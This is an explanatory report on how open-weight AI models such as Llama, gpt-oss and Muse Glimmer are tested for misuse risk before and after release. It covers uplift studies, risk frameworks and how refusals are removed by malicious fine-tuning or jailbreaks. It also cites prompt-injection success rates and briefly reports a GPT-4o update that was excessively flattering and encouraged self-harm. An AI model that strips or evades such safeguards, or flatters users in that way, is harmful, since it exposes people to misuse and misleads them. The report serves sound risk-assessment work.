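# How open-weight AI models are assessed before and after release: Meta, Chinese developers, government testers and outside researchers compared

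## What an assessment of an open-weight release has to establish

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A closed model such as OpenAI's o3 stays on servers its developer controls, and users can reach it only through an app or a programming interface. People often call open-weight models "open source", though most developers do not release the training data or training code.

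Open weights let an organisation run a model on its own machines without sending data back to the developer, and they let researchers study the model's internals rather than only its outputs. The same access also helps someone who wants to carry out a cyberattack or produce a dangerous pathogen. In a release assessment, a developer, a government body or an outside research group tests the model and judges this danger, either before the weights are released or soon after.

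### What changes once the weights are public

Developers protect closed models in two layers. Model-level safeguards, chiefly training to refuse harmful requests, are part of the weights. System-level safeguards run on the host's servers and include filters on prompts and answers, monitoring for abuse, and account bans. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that system-level safeguards depend on control over access, which the developer loses by publishing the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters. OpenAI called its 2025 document *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, rather than using its usual term "system card", because other people will build the systems around the models, and some of them will have to recreate protections that OpenAI's own products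 include.

That leaves the model's refusals, which are easy to remove. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new material; malicious fine-tuning does this to remove a model's refusals or raise its ability in a dangerous field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences researchers have built against malicious fine-tuning. When other teams attacked those defences, the best held for several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that held for thousands of steps. Thousands of text models whose makers deliberately disabled the safeguards already circulate.

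*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, points out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it. Most users will never try to strip the safeguards themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many lack the skill or the incentive, and names highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. The framework also notes that the largest models need so much computing power to run and retrain that their misuse should be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

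The developer of a closed model can also undo a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies would still work. A corrected version would help only the users who chose to install it, and anyone who wanted the flaw would keep the old version.

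Filtering hazardous material out of the training data can protect a model even after its weights are released, because an attacker can't unlock knowledge the model never learned. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences available, but the evidence for it is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite strong results in biology and an attempt on gpt-oss that had no visible effect. A filtered model can also still use dangerous material that a user pastes into the prompt. An assessor therefore has to test whether the model has the hazardous knowledge, even if the developer tried to filter it out.

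### Ability, refusal and the worst case

Testers can ask what a model can do, whether the version the developer published refuses harmful requests, and what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Two developers each publish a model, one called Alder and the other Birch. Testers send each model 200 plainly harmful requests about biology, and each refuses 196. They also ask each model 100 hard but innocently worded questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, which neither has reason to refuse. Then they maliciously fine-tune a copy of each model and repeat both tests.

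| Invented result | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, as shipped | 98% | 98% |
| Laboratory questions answered correctly, as shipped | 15% | 60% |
| Harmful requests refused, after malicious fine-tuning | 1% | 1% |
| Laboratory questions answered correctly, after malicious fine-tuning | 20% | 75% |

The two models have identical refusal rates before and after, yet Birch in the wrong hands is a competent laboratory adviser and Alder is a poor one. The 98% refusal rate describes what happens when someone downloads the model and types in a request. It doesn't show what someone could get by retraining the model first. Refusals can also hide ability. If the testers had worded their laboratory questions as open requests for a weapon, both models would have refused and scored near zero, and Birch would have looked as harmless as Alder. Testing with jailbreaks, which are prompts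 that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, only partly solves this problem, because it measures how well the refusals withstand clever wording but not what further training could add.

OpenAI found the same effect in its own model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues against estimating harm from how often the released version refuses, as developers of earlier open-weight models had done. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the team took gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and trained its refusals down to almost nothing. To simulate a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, they also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored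 zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference, and no version completed an attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, without hints. Across both fields, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the closed model o3 on most tests. In biology it was level with or somewhat ahead of three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached the company's "High" level, which in biology means meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, and OpenAI released the model. The team did not fine-tune the three rival open models, so their worst case remains unknown. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, since it makes the rivals look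 weaker than they are.

### The parts of an assessment

How much a release assessment can establish depends on seven choices: which version is tested, how its capabilities are elicited, which fields are covered, what baseline the results are compared with, what threshold is set for release, when the testing is done and what is published.

An assessment first has to establish which version of the model was tested, because a result for one version does not carry over to the others. A tester may run the model as shipped, a copy that no longer refuses, or a copy trained for a dangerous field. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge an open-weight model by the greatest capability a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning. Government testers do not always meet this demanding standard. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, states in its *Assessment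 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it tested no version without its trained refusals.

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, budget or training. Too little elicitation produces a low score that can't be distinguished from a safe model's. AISI says it did no special elicitation in its July 2026 cyber tests and so probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. The right amount depends on the attacker one has in mind, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget behind it. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

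No assessment covers every area of risk, and assessors often decide what to leave out before any testing. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI self-improvement, the remaining area in its framework, because it considered the model far from dangerous there. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control over AI out of their guidelines because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. Both judgements may well be right, but a reassuring result in cybersecurity is not evidence about biology, so readers need to know which areas nobody examined.

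An assessment also needs a baseline. Assessors of absolute risk ask how close a model comes to enabling serious harm, and often compare it with human experts. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond the tools people already have, so assessing it requires a comparison with existing models. Those models can change within weeks. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison for gpt-oss, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing. Their scores helped to support the conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Wallace and colleagues themselves raise a weakness of assessing marginal risk. If ten models in a row each score three points above the last, the tenth scores thirty points above the original baseline, but no single release looks responsible for the increase.

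Someone also has to decide what result would stop a release, ideally before seeing the results. Tse and colleagues propose three zones. Developers would release green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or to restricted groups, and hold red ones back. They would set the threshold for dangerous ability lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because open-weight models have fewer safeguards, but they leave how much lower to a holistic judgement. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the gpt-oss method, asked OpenAI for clear criteria for "High". It learned that OpenAI had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but the company shared neither the thresholds nor its reasoning. Meta also sets its own risk thresholds. When a developer keeps its thresholds private, outsiders cannot check its release decision, even though they can check the scores.

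Timing matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, where a late test can still lead to a fix. Once the weights are public, a test can only warn defenders and inform the next release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. Some developers gain time by releasing in stages. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders as possible stages, with evidence from each stage determining whether access widens further. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai.

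How much of this an outsider can verify depends on what the developer publishes. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models released between January and October 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after adversarial fine-tuning or similar tampering; the reports on Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 did not mention such tests. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may run tests without reporting them.

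Outside review is useful only to the extent that the reviewer can report freely. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval, and removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Wallace and colleagues had a better reason for withholding details. They described their fine-tuning only in outline and kept the resulting weights private, since a full recipe would have helped the attackers they were imitating.

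## Meta's assessments of Llama, 2023 to 2025

Meta released three generations of its Llama models between July 2023 and April 2025. It mostly tested Llama 2 on whether it refused harmful requests. For Llama 3.1, it ran experiments with people to see whether the model helped them break into a computer or plan a chemical or biological attack. In February 2025, Meta said which findings would stop it from releasing a model. Two months later it released Llama 4, with far less detail about its tests than it had given for Llama 3.1.

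### Llama 2 and the first cyber benchmarks

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper Meta published with the model, describes safety testing that relied heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud. Meta tracked how many prompts each tester found per hour that drew a forbidden answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds as Meta used the findings in further training. Human raters also judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts and found violations about as often as in rival models' answers, or less often.

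Meta covered weapons in a few lines. Testers checked whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and Meta reported that the findings were "marginal" and that it had mitigated them. It did not describe the tasks or compare the results with what a person could do using a search engine. Meta presumably mitigated the findings by training the models further to refuse such requests, and an attacker can undo that training.

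One experiment in the paper came close to testing a modified variant. To find out whether safety training made the model less useful, Meta trained six versions with different amounts of safety data, from none to all of roughly 100,000 examples, and scored each for safety and helpfulness. On average, the safety training did not make the model less helpful. The result also suggests that a copy without the safety training is about as useful as one with it, which would benefit an attacker. Meta did not measure what the version with no safety data could do in biology or hacking.

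Meta also published the pretrained Llama 2 models, which had not gone through safety training. It had chosen not to filter their training data aggressively, and told users to add protections before deploying them. Someone who wanted a Llama 2 without trained refusals could therefore download one from Meta, although a pretrained model is less convenient to use than a chat model.

Meta's first public cybersecurity benchmark came out five months after Llama 2's release, too late to inform it. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. On average, they complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks, so refusals were unreliable even in unmodified models. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added small exploit-writing tasks and tests of prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions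 that conflict with the ones it should follow. Between 26% and 41% of the injections succeeded against each model tested, including Llama 3 70B.

### The Llama 3.1 hacking experiment

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. Meta described the safety tests in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and published a separate paper on cybersecurity, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The cybersecurity paper separates risks to third parties, whom an attacker might target with the model's help, from risks to developers who build products on the model. Only the tests of risks to third parties help much in assessing the danger from someone who downloads the weights to attack other people.

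The most ambitious of these was an uplift study, which compares people doing a task with the model to people doing it without. Meta advertised for volunteers among its employees. Of the 141 who came forward, 62 finished: 31 experts with a background in offensive security and 31 "novices", who worked in technical jobs or were at least familiar with a Linux terminal.

Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine with the help of a search engine. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour on a different machine with both the search engine and the 405B model in a chat window. Both machines were among the easier ones on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers, and half of each group attacked the machines in the opposite order. The four checkpoints were scanning the network, finding a weakness, getting in, and taking full control. Participants timed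 themselves, and the study lead corrected their reports against a record of what they had typed.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints passed with the model, compared with without | 39 against 32 (22% more) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per comparable checkpoint | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference in completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |

No novice took full control of a machine in either hour. Wan and colleagues concluded that the model gave no statistically significant uplift over a search engine. Of the 31 novices, 22 thought they had learned faster with the model, but participants' opinions of it barely correlated with the time they saved.

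### What "no significant uplift" can exclude

A p-value of 0.34 means that if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. So the result gives little reason to believe either that the model helped novices or that it didn't. By a rough calculation (not Meta's) that treats each checkpoint as an independent event, the totals in the table are compatible with anything from a quarter fewer checkpoints with the model to nearly twice as many. The study makes a tenfold improvement on these tasks very unlikely, but a real improvement of 22%, the size observed, remains possible.

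Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects, and in the appendix they decline to say whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias in the design. They are less careful in the main text, where they call the uplift "negligible".

The result is even harder to interpret because every participant used the model in the second hour. Practice from the first hour could have made the model look more helpful than it was, while sessions that overran into participants' meetings could have made it look less helpful. Meta could have separated the effect of the model from the effect of going second by giving half the participants the model in the first hour.

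The firmest finding is that none of the 31 novices took over an easy machine in an hour with the model's help. The sample was small, though. If one in eleven such novices could do it, a group of 31 would still have no successes about one time in twenty. An attacker could also use the model for months instead of an hour, and Meta's technically trained employees may not resemble the people who would misuse it.

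### The chemical and biological study

Meta designed its other uplift study better in some respects, but published much less about the outcome. Each two-person team had either low-skill people with no formal training or moderate-skill people with some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack, covering how to acquire the agent, produce it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it.

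The control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, read PDFs, run code and consult a preloaded library of several hundred relevant scientific papers. Giving the models these tools was a serious attempt to elicit their capabilities. Using separate control teams avoided the practice effect that made the hacking experiment's results harder to interpret.

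Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each stage of every plan for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements after seeing the other experts' judgements, and Meta combined the results into a single score for each plan. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it looked separately at the 70B and 405B models or at chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

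*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not give the number of teams in the study or their scores. Meta ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample is needed to detect an effect of a given size, but the paper doesn't state what effect size Meta used. With 20 teams in each condition, a conventional design would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, enough to lift an average plan above roughly four fifths of the unaided ones. With 100 teams in each, it would detect differences of about 0.4 or more. Readers therefore can't tell whether Meta excluded a moderate benefit or only a large one. The separate results for each model and weapon type must rest on fewer teams than the overall result.

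Another limitation is that the specialists judged only written attack plans, so the study could not show whether Llama would help someone carry one out, for example after a failed laboratory experiment. Meta also recruited no highly skilled teams, who might use such a model quite differently.

### Which version of Llama 3.1 Meta tested

Meta clearly used models without the usual refusals in one test, a simulation of spear-phishing, which means tricking a particular person with a tailored message. Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 because, they explained, they did not want safety tuning to obscure what the models could do. The models tried to persuade 250 simulated victims, played by another Llama model, to do things like open a malicious attachment. A judge model rated the 405B model successful in 14% of its attempts and the smaller 70B model in 24%. Four human graders,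 working from a small sample, gave 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

It is less clear which version of the model the participants in the hacking experiment used. Wan and colleagues call it an "unmoderated" 405B without explaining the word where they use it. They could mean a helpful-only version, or the ordinary model without an outside filter on its prompts and answers. In a sample exchange they published, the model lists a network printer's weaknesses without objecting.

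Meta doesn't state whether the model could refuse requests in the chemical and biological study. This is probably the most important omission in its account of Llama 3.1. If the ordinary refusals were in place, a team that asked openly for help with a weapon might have been refused, gone back to the internet, and done little better than a control team. A finding of no uplift would then partly reflect the refusals.

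Meta reported no test of a Llama model that it had trained to be better at a dangerous task. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss a year later. The Llama 3 red team concentrated on attacks made through prompts because it considered them more realistic. But Meta's own model card for Llama 3.1 tells developers that they may fine-tune the models. Wan and colleagues wrote that future evaluations could fine-tune models for a specific risk, and warned that attackers who did so might build better hacking agents than the researchers had.

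Meta's researchers used a fairly basic hacking agent. They gave the 405B model a Linux machine, a short list of leaked passwords and a Windows server to attack, and let it issue commands for 100 rounds. In 23 runs, the model was good at finding open ports and running services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The researchers did not ask it to reason step by step or plan first. They also cite work at Google in which better tools and software around a model raised scores on the previous version of CyberSecEval up to twentyfold. Their conclusion that the risk of autonomous attacks was low therefore applies to a model working with little help.

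### The dispute over Llama's safeguards

Critics argued that Meta's protections could not stop anyone who wanted to misuse the models. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* followed a Reuters report that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools. It cites a study that put the cost of removing Llama 2's safety training at $200. The article says that people can jailbreak closed models too, but that the developers of those models can respond. Meta did not reply when Transformer asked how often it enforced Llama's terms of use.

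Meta's publications answer this kind of criticism in two ways. The first is that the companies deploying Llama will add their own protections. With Llama 3.1, Meta released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, and Wan and colleagues expected every deployment to include guardrails of this sort. When Llama Guard 3 screened both prompts and answers, it cut the 405B model's compliance with requests for help in cyberattacks by about half. A business running a chatbot would want such a filter, and Wan and colleagues recommend filters to "benign" hosts, but an attacker running Llama won't install one.

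The protections trained into the weights are hard to assess even in the version Meta shipped. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 405B model complied with 10.4% of malicious requests to run code. Wan and colleagues report 1% for what appears to be the same test, and neither paper explains the difference alongside its figure.

The other answer, about marginal risk, is much stronger. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) reported no "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 405B in either cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Wan and colleagues likewise judged Llama unlikely to be more dangerous to third parties than models people could already use. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons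 than the internet did. It said future models might, and called for more research on the risk that open weights add.

Removing Llama's refusals costs $200, but that hardly matters if an unrestricted copy is no more use to an attacker than a search engine. Meta's tests support this argument only if the testers used an unrestricted copy. They did for phishing and perhaps for hacking, but Meta does not make clear whether they did for biological and chemical weapons, where a mistake could kill the most people. The comparison with closed rivals is also incomplete. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly better at phishing than Llama, but OpenAI, unlike Meta, could cut off a phisher it caught.

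Outsiders had few ways to check Meta's assessment of Llama 3.1. Meta's announcement mentions external experts and work with the US standards institute NIST on common definitions and evaluations, but it doesn't report a government test of the model itself. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) noted that the model's training run, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was large enough to require registration and basic testing under a law the advocacy group had proposed. The proposal would have required a full licence application only at 10²⁶ operations.

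### The Frontier AI Framework

In May 2024 Meta signed an international commitment to publish rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release, and in February 2025 it published them as the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025). The framework begins with six catastrophes Meta wants to prevent. Three involve computers: automated break-ins at well-defended companies, automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud large enough to cause widespread economic damage. The other three involve chemical and biological weapons, from helping low-skilled people obtain known weapons to helping experts create new biological ones. For each catastrophe, Meta describes threat scenarios, which are the steps essential to causing it, and rates a model by how much it helps someone carry them out.

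| Level | What puts a model there | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts |
| High | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | Withholds release, restricts access to a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
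| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift | Releases the model, with mitigations that depend on the results and the type of release |

The framework therefore rules out open release of a model that gives an attacker significant help, even if that help falls well short of making the attack possible. This is a surprisingly strict rule for a company so committed to open release. But Meta sets no numerical limit for "significant", arguing that the science of evaluation can't yet support one, and leaves the judgement to senior staff advised by experts.

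Meta sets a demanding standard by defining "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two developers each had a model that could run the same attack, neither model would reach the critical level. Meta also considers only catastrophes that nobody can already cause with existing tools. Marginal risk, which Meta had used as an argument in defence of Llama 3.1, is now part of its definition of danger. A new model is therefore less likely to be classed as critical as the models already available become more capable.

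The framework only partly addresses what happens to weights after release. Meta commits to considering how an attacker might enhance a model, and to equipping the version it tests with the tools and supporting software an attacker could add. It may also consider the attacker's money and access to computing power. The main text never mentions outsiders retraining the model or removing its refusals, though a generous reader could take "enhance" to include fine-tuning. Its discussion of testing whether mitigations withstand jailbreaks refers to models that Meta is not considering for external release.

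The framework leaves a possible loophole. Meta can move a model from high to moderate risk by adding mitigations such as fine-tuning, misuse filters, geographic restrictions and staged release. These could all reduce the risk from a model on Meta's own servers, but once the weights are public, an attacker can bypass them. The framework requires Meta to judge risk under the planned type of release, and a careful assessor would discount such measures for an open model, but the text doesn't explicitly require this.

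The Center for AI Policy praised Meta for conceding that some models may be too dangerous to release, but objected that the framework covers only deliberate misuse, not harm from AI agents acting on their own.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The safeguards section of their model card, Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, uses some of the framework's language but does not give the risk level Meta assigned to either model. Under the framework, a full release implies that Meta judged the risk to be moderate or lower.

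| | Llama 3.1 research papers | Llama 4 model card |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological tests | Uplift study, with its tasks, tools and scoring but not its sample size | "Expert-designed and other targeted evaluations", with no further description |
| Chemical and biological result | No significant uplift | None given |
| Cyber tests | Uplift study with 62 people, phishing simulation, hacking agent, small exploit-writing puzzles | Challenges in automating attacks, exploiting weaknesses and automating harmful workflows |
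| Cyber result | Scores, times and p-values, with comparisons to named rivals | One sentence |
| Test without refusals | Yes for phishing, unclear for the uplift studies | Not stated |
| Test after training for a dangerous field | None reported | None reported |

In its one sentence on cyber risk, Meta says that Llama 4 does not "introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". Meta says it identified the abilities an attacker would need and tested Llama 4 and peer models for them, but it doesn't name the peers or give any scores. For chemical and biological weapons, it explains what the evaluations were meant to find out but doesn't say what they found.

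A model card is shorter than a research paper and naturally gives less detail, but the safeguards section points to no fuller account of these tests. The lack of detail is awkward because the release came so soon after the framework. The case for open release now rested entirely on a finding that the model gave no significant uplift, and outsiders had less evidence for that finding than they'd had for Llama 3.1. Llama 4's licence expressly allows users to modify the model, yet the safeguards section does not mention testing a copy modified to cause harm.

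## Meta's assessments of Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta released no new language models for a year after Llama 4. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark but did not release the weights. It then released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and a much larger one, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. Meta's assessment of Muse Spark matters here because both open models descend from the Muse Spark line and Meta took two of Glimmer's three risk ratings from that assessment.

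### The closed Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its assistant, Meta AI. The Decoder, in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, described it as Meta's first model without open weights. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, wrote on 20 April that Meta had published the full 158-page safety report the previous week, after the launch.

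Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* applies the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which keeps the "high" and "moderate" levels of the 2025 framework and adds loss of human control to the list of risks. A model is high risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of Meta's threat scenarios. Meta can still deploy such a model if it shows that safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

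Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards was high risk in chemistry and biology. The most direct evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta developed with the company Faculty. Each task represents a bottleneck, a step that would otherwise stop or slow someone trying to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The experts who designed the tasks wrote a points-based marking scheme for each one. Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they averaged at least 50% of the points and "likely enabling" if they averaged at least 70%.

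Meta tested a "helpful-only" version that had not gone through alignment training. This version still refused fairly often because its training included some safety data, so Meta added a jailbreak to the instructions and discarded any remaining refusals. It ran the same tasks on three open-weight models, which it did not name.

| Tasks on which answers were at least "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
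|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

These scores could be too low or too high. Meta gave the models no tools or internet access, and it expects a model with both to do significantly better. But it also left out the experts' lists of "critical failures" because the experts disagreed about them, so an answer could earn 70% of the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt. Open model A graded every answer, including its own, which may have raised its scores. A separate group of consultants read some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that they could lower barriers for an attacker.

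Open model A, which anyone could already download, did about as well as Muse Spark. Meta defended Llama 3.1 by arguing that it added little to what people could already use. The same argument would have favoured Muse Spark, but Meta rated it high risk based on what it could do in absolute terms.

### Safeguards that depend on Meta's servers

To bring the rating down to moderate, Meta relied on refusals, on mechanisms to deter people who keep trying to misuse the model, and on monitoring of users' activity over time. The last two work only if the host can see what users are doing.

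Meta's refusal figure also comes from its hosted assistant, tested with system-level safeguards running. Meta AI refused 98% of the harmful prompts in BioTIER, a biosecurity benchmark, while Kimi K2.5 refused 21% and DeepSeek-R1 13%. Meta's result doesn't show how often the weights alone would refuse.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". That assumption is reasonable for a closed model unless someone steals the weights. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons. The model was then available only in Meta's own products, and Meta said future deployments would trigger the fuller assessment.

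Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as moderate even before safeguards. The model solved 65.4% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark on the first attempt, compared with the 93.0% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 70% of a set of isolated hacking tasks but completed none of ten attacks that spanned several machines. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran some of the tests in collaboration with Meta, using its own multi-stage scenarios and shorter tasks, and describes them in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

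Meta revised the cyber rating for the next version. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published on 9 July, gives that version a Cybench score of 92.9%. The score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 43.5% to 59.0%. Meta could no longer rule out that the model was high risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. It again used refusals and monitoring to bring both ratings down to moderate, and it opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API.

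### Muse Glimmer's model card

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, a model card from August 2026, offers the full-precision weights "for fine-tuning and research" under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so modifying the model is an intended use. Other companies also redistribute it, including Unsloth, whose *Muse-Glimmer-30B* is a separate copy with instructions for running it.

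Meta says Glimmer falls outside its framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Its preparedness team assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas. The team tested Glimmer in chemistry and biology and inferred the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from Muse Spark's.

The table shows the chemical and biological scores on Glimmer's card, as percentages. The last column gives Muse Spark's scores from the April report. The first three tests cover practical laboratory problems in molecular biology, work with human pathogens, and virology. The two WMDP tests are multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and ProtocolQA tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols.

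| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

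Small differences between scores in the table mean little, because nominally the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.0% on the molecular biology test in Meta's April report and 46.2% in its July report.

Glimmer is roughly level with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, the two models of similar size. Meta also says that Glimmer has "strictly lower capabilities than larger open-weight models", and concludes that it is unlikely to enable new threats. The comparison is correct for Kimi K3, the only larger open-weight model on the card, but not for Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, which is also much larger than Glimmer. In Meta's April report, Maverick scored 26.1% on the virology test and 64.7% on ProtocolQA, well below Glimmer on both. Meta probably meant the best of the larger models, in which case its argument still holds, since an attacker can download Kimi K3 instead.

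But this is an argument about marginal risk, a kind of argument Meta had not accepted for Muse Spark four months earlier. A comparison with Muse Spark, which Meta rated high risk before safeguards, is more useful for judging whether Glimmer is dangerous in absolute terms. Glimmer is about 13 points behind Muse Spark in molecular biology and virology, but only 3 points behind on human pathogens and 2 on the biology questions in WMDP. Meta considers the WMDP questions too easy to separate leading models, so the laboratory tests are better evidence that Glimmer is less dangerous.

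The bottleneck tasks would be even better evidence. Meta ran them on Glimmer and reports that the result was consistent with a rating of moderate or lower, but the card gives no scores. It also doesn't state whether Meta used a helpful-only version. The card refers readers to the Muse Spark report for the methods. Meta used a helpful-only version there when refusals interfered with testing, so it may well have done the same for Glimmer. The card mentions no test of a copy fine-tuned for chemistry or biology.

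### When a stronger model's rating covers a weaker one

An inferred rating is a risk level given to a model without testing it in the relevant field, because a stronger model already received that level. Meta reasoned that Muse Spark 1.0 was rated moderate for cybersecurity and loss of control, and Glimmer was "broadly weaker", so Glimmer's risk in both areas was moderate or lower. This approach saves effort and is often sensible, because if a stronger model can't carry out an attack, a weaker one probably can't either.

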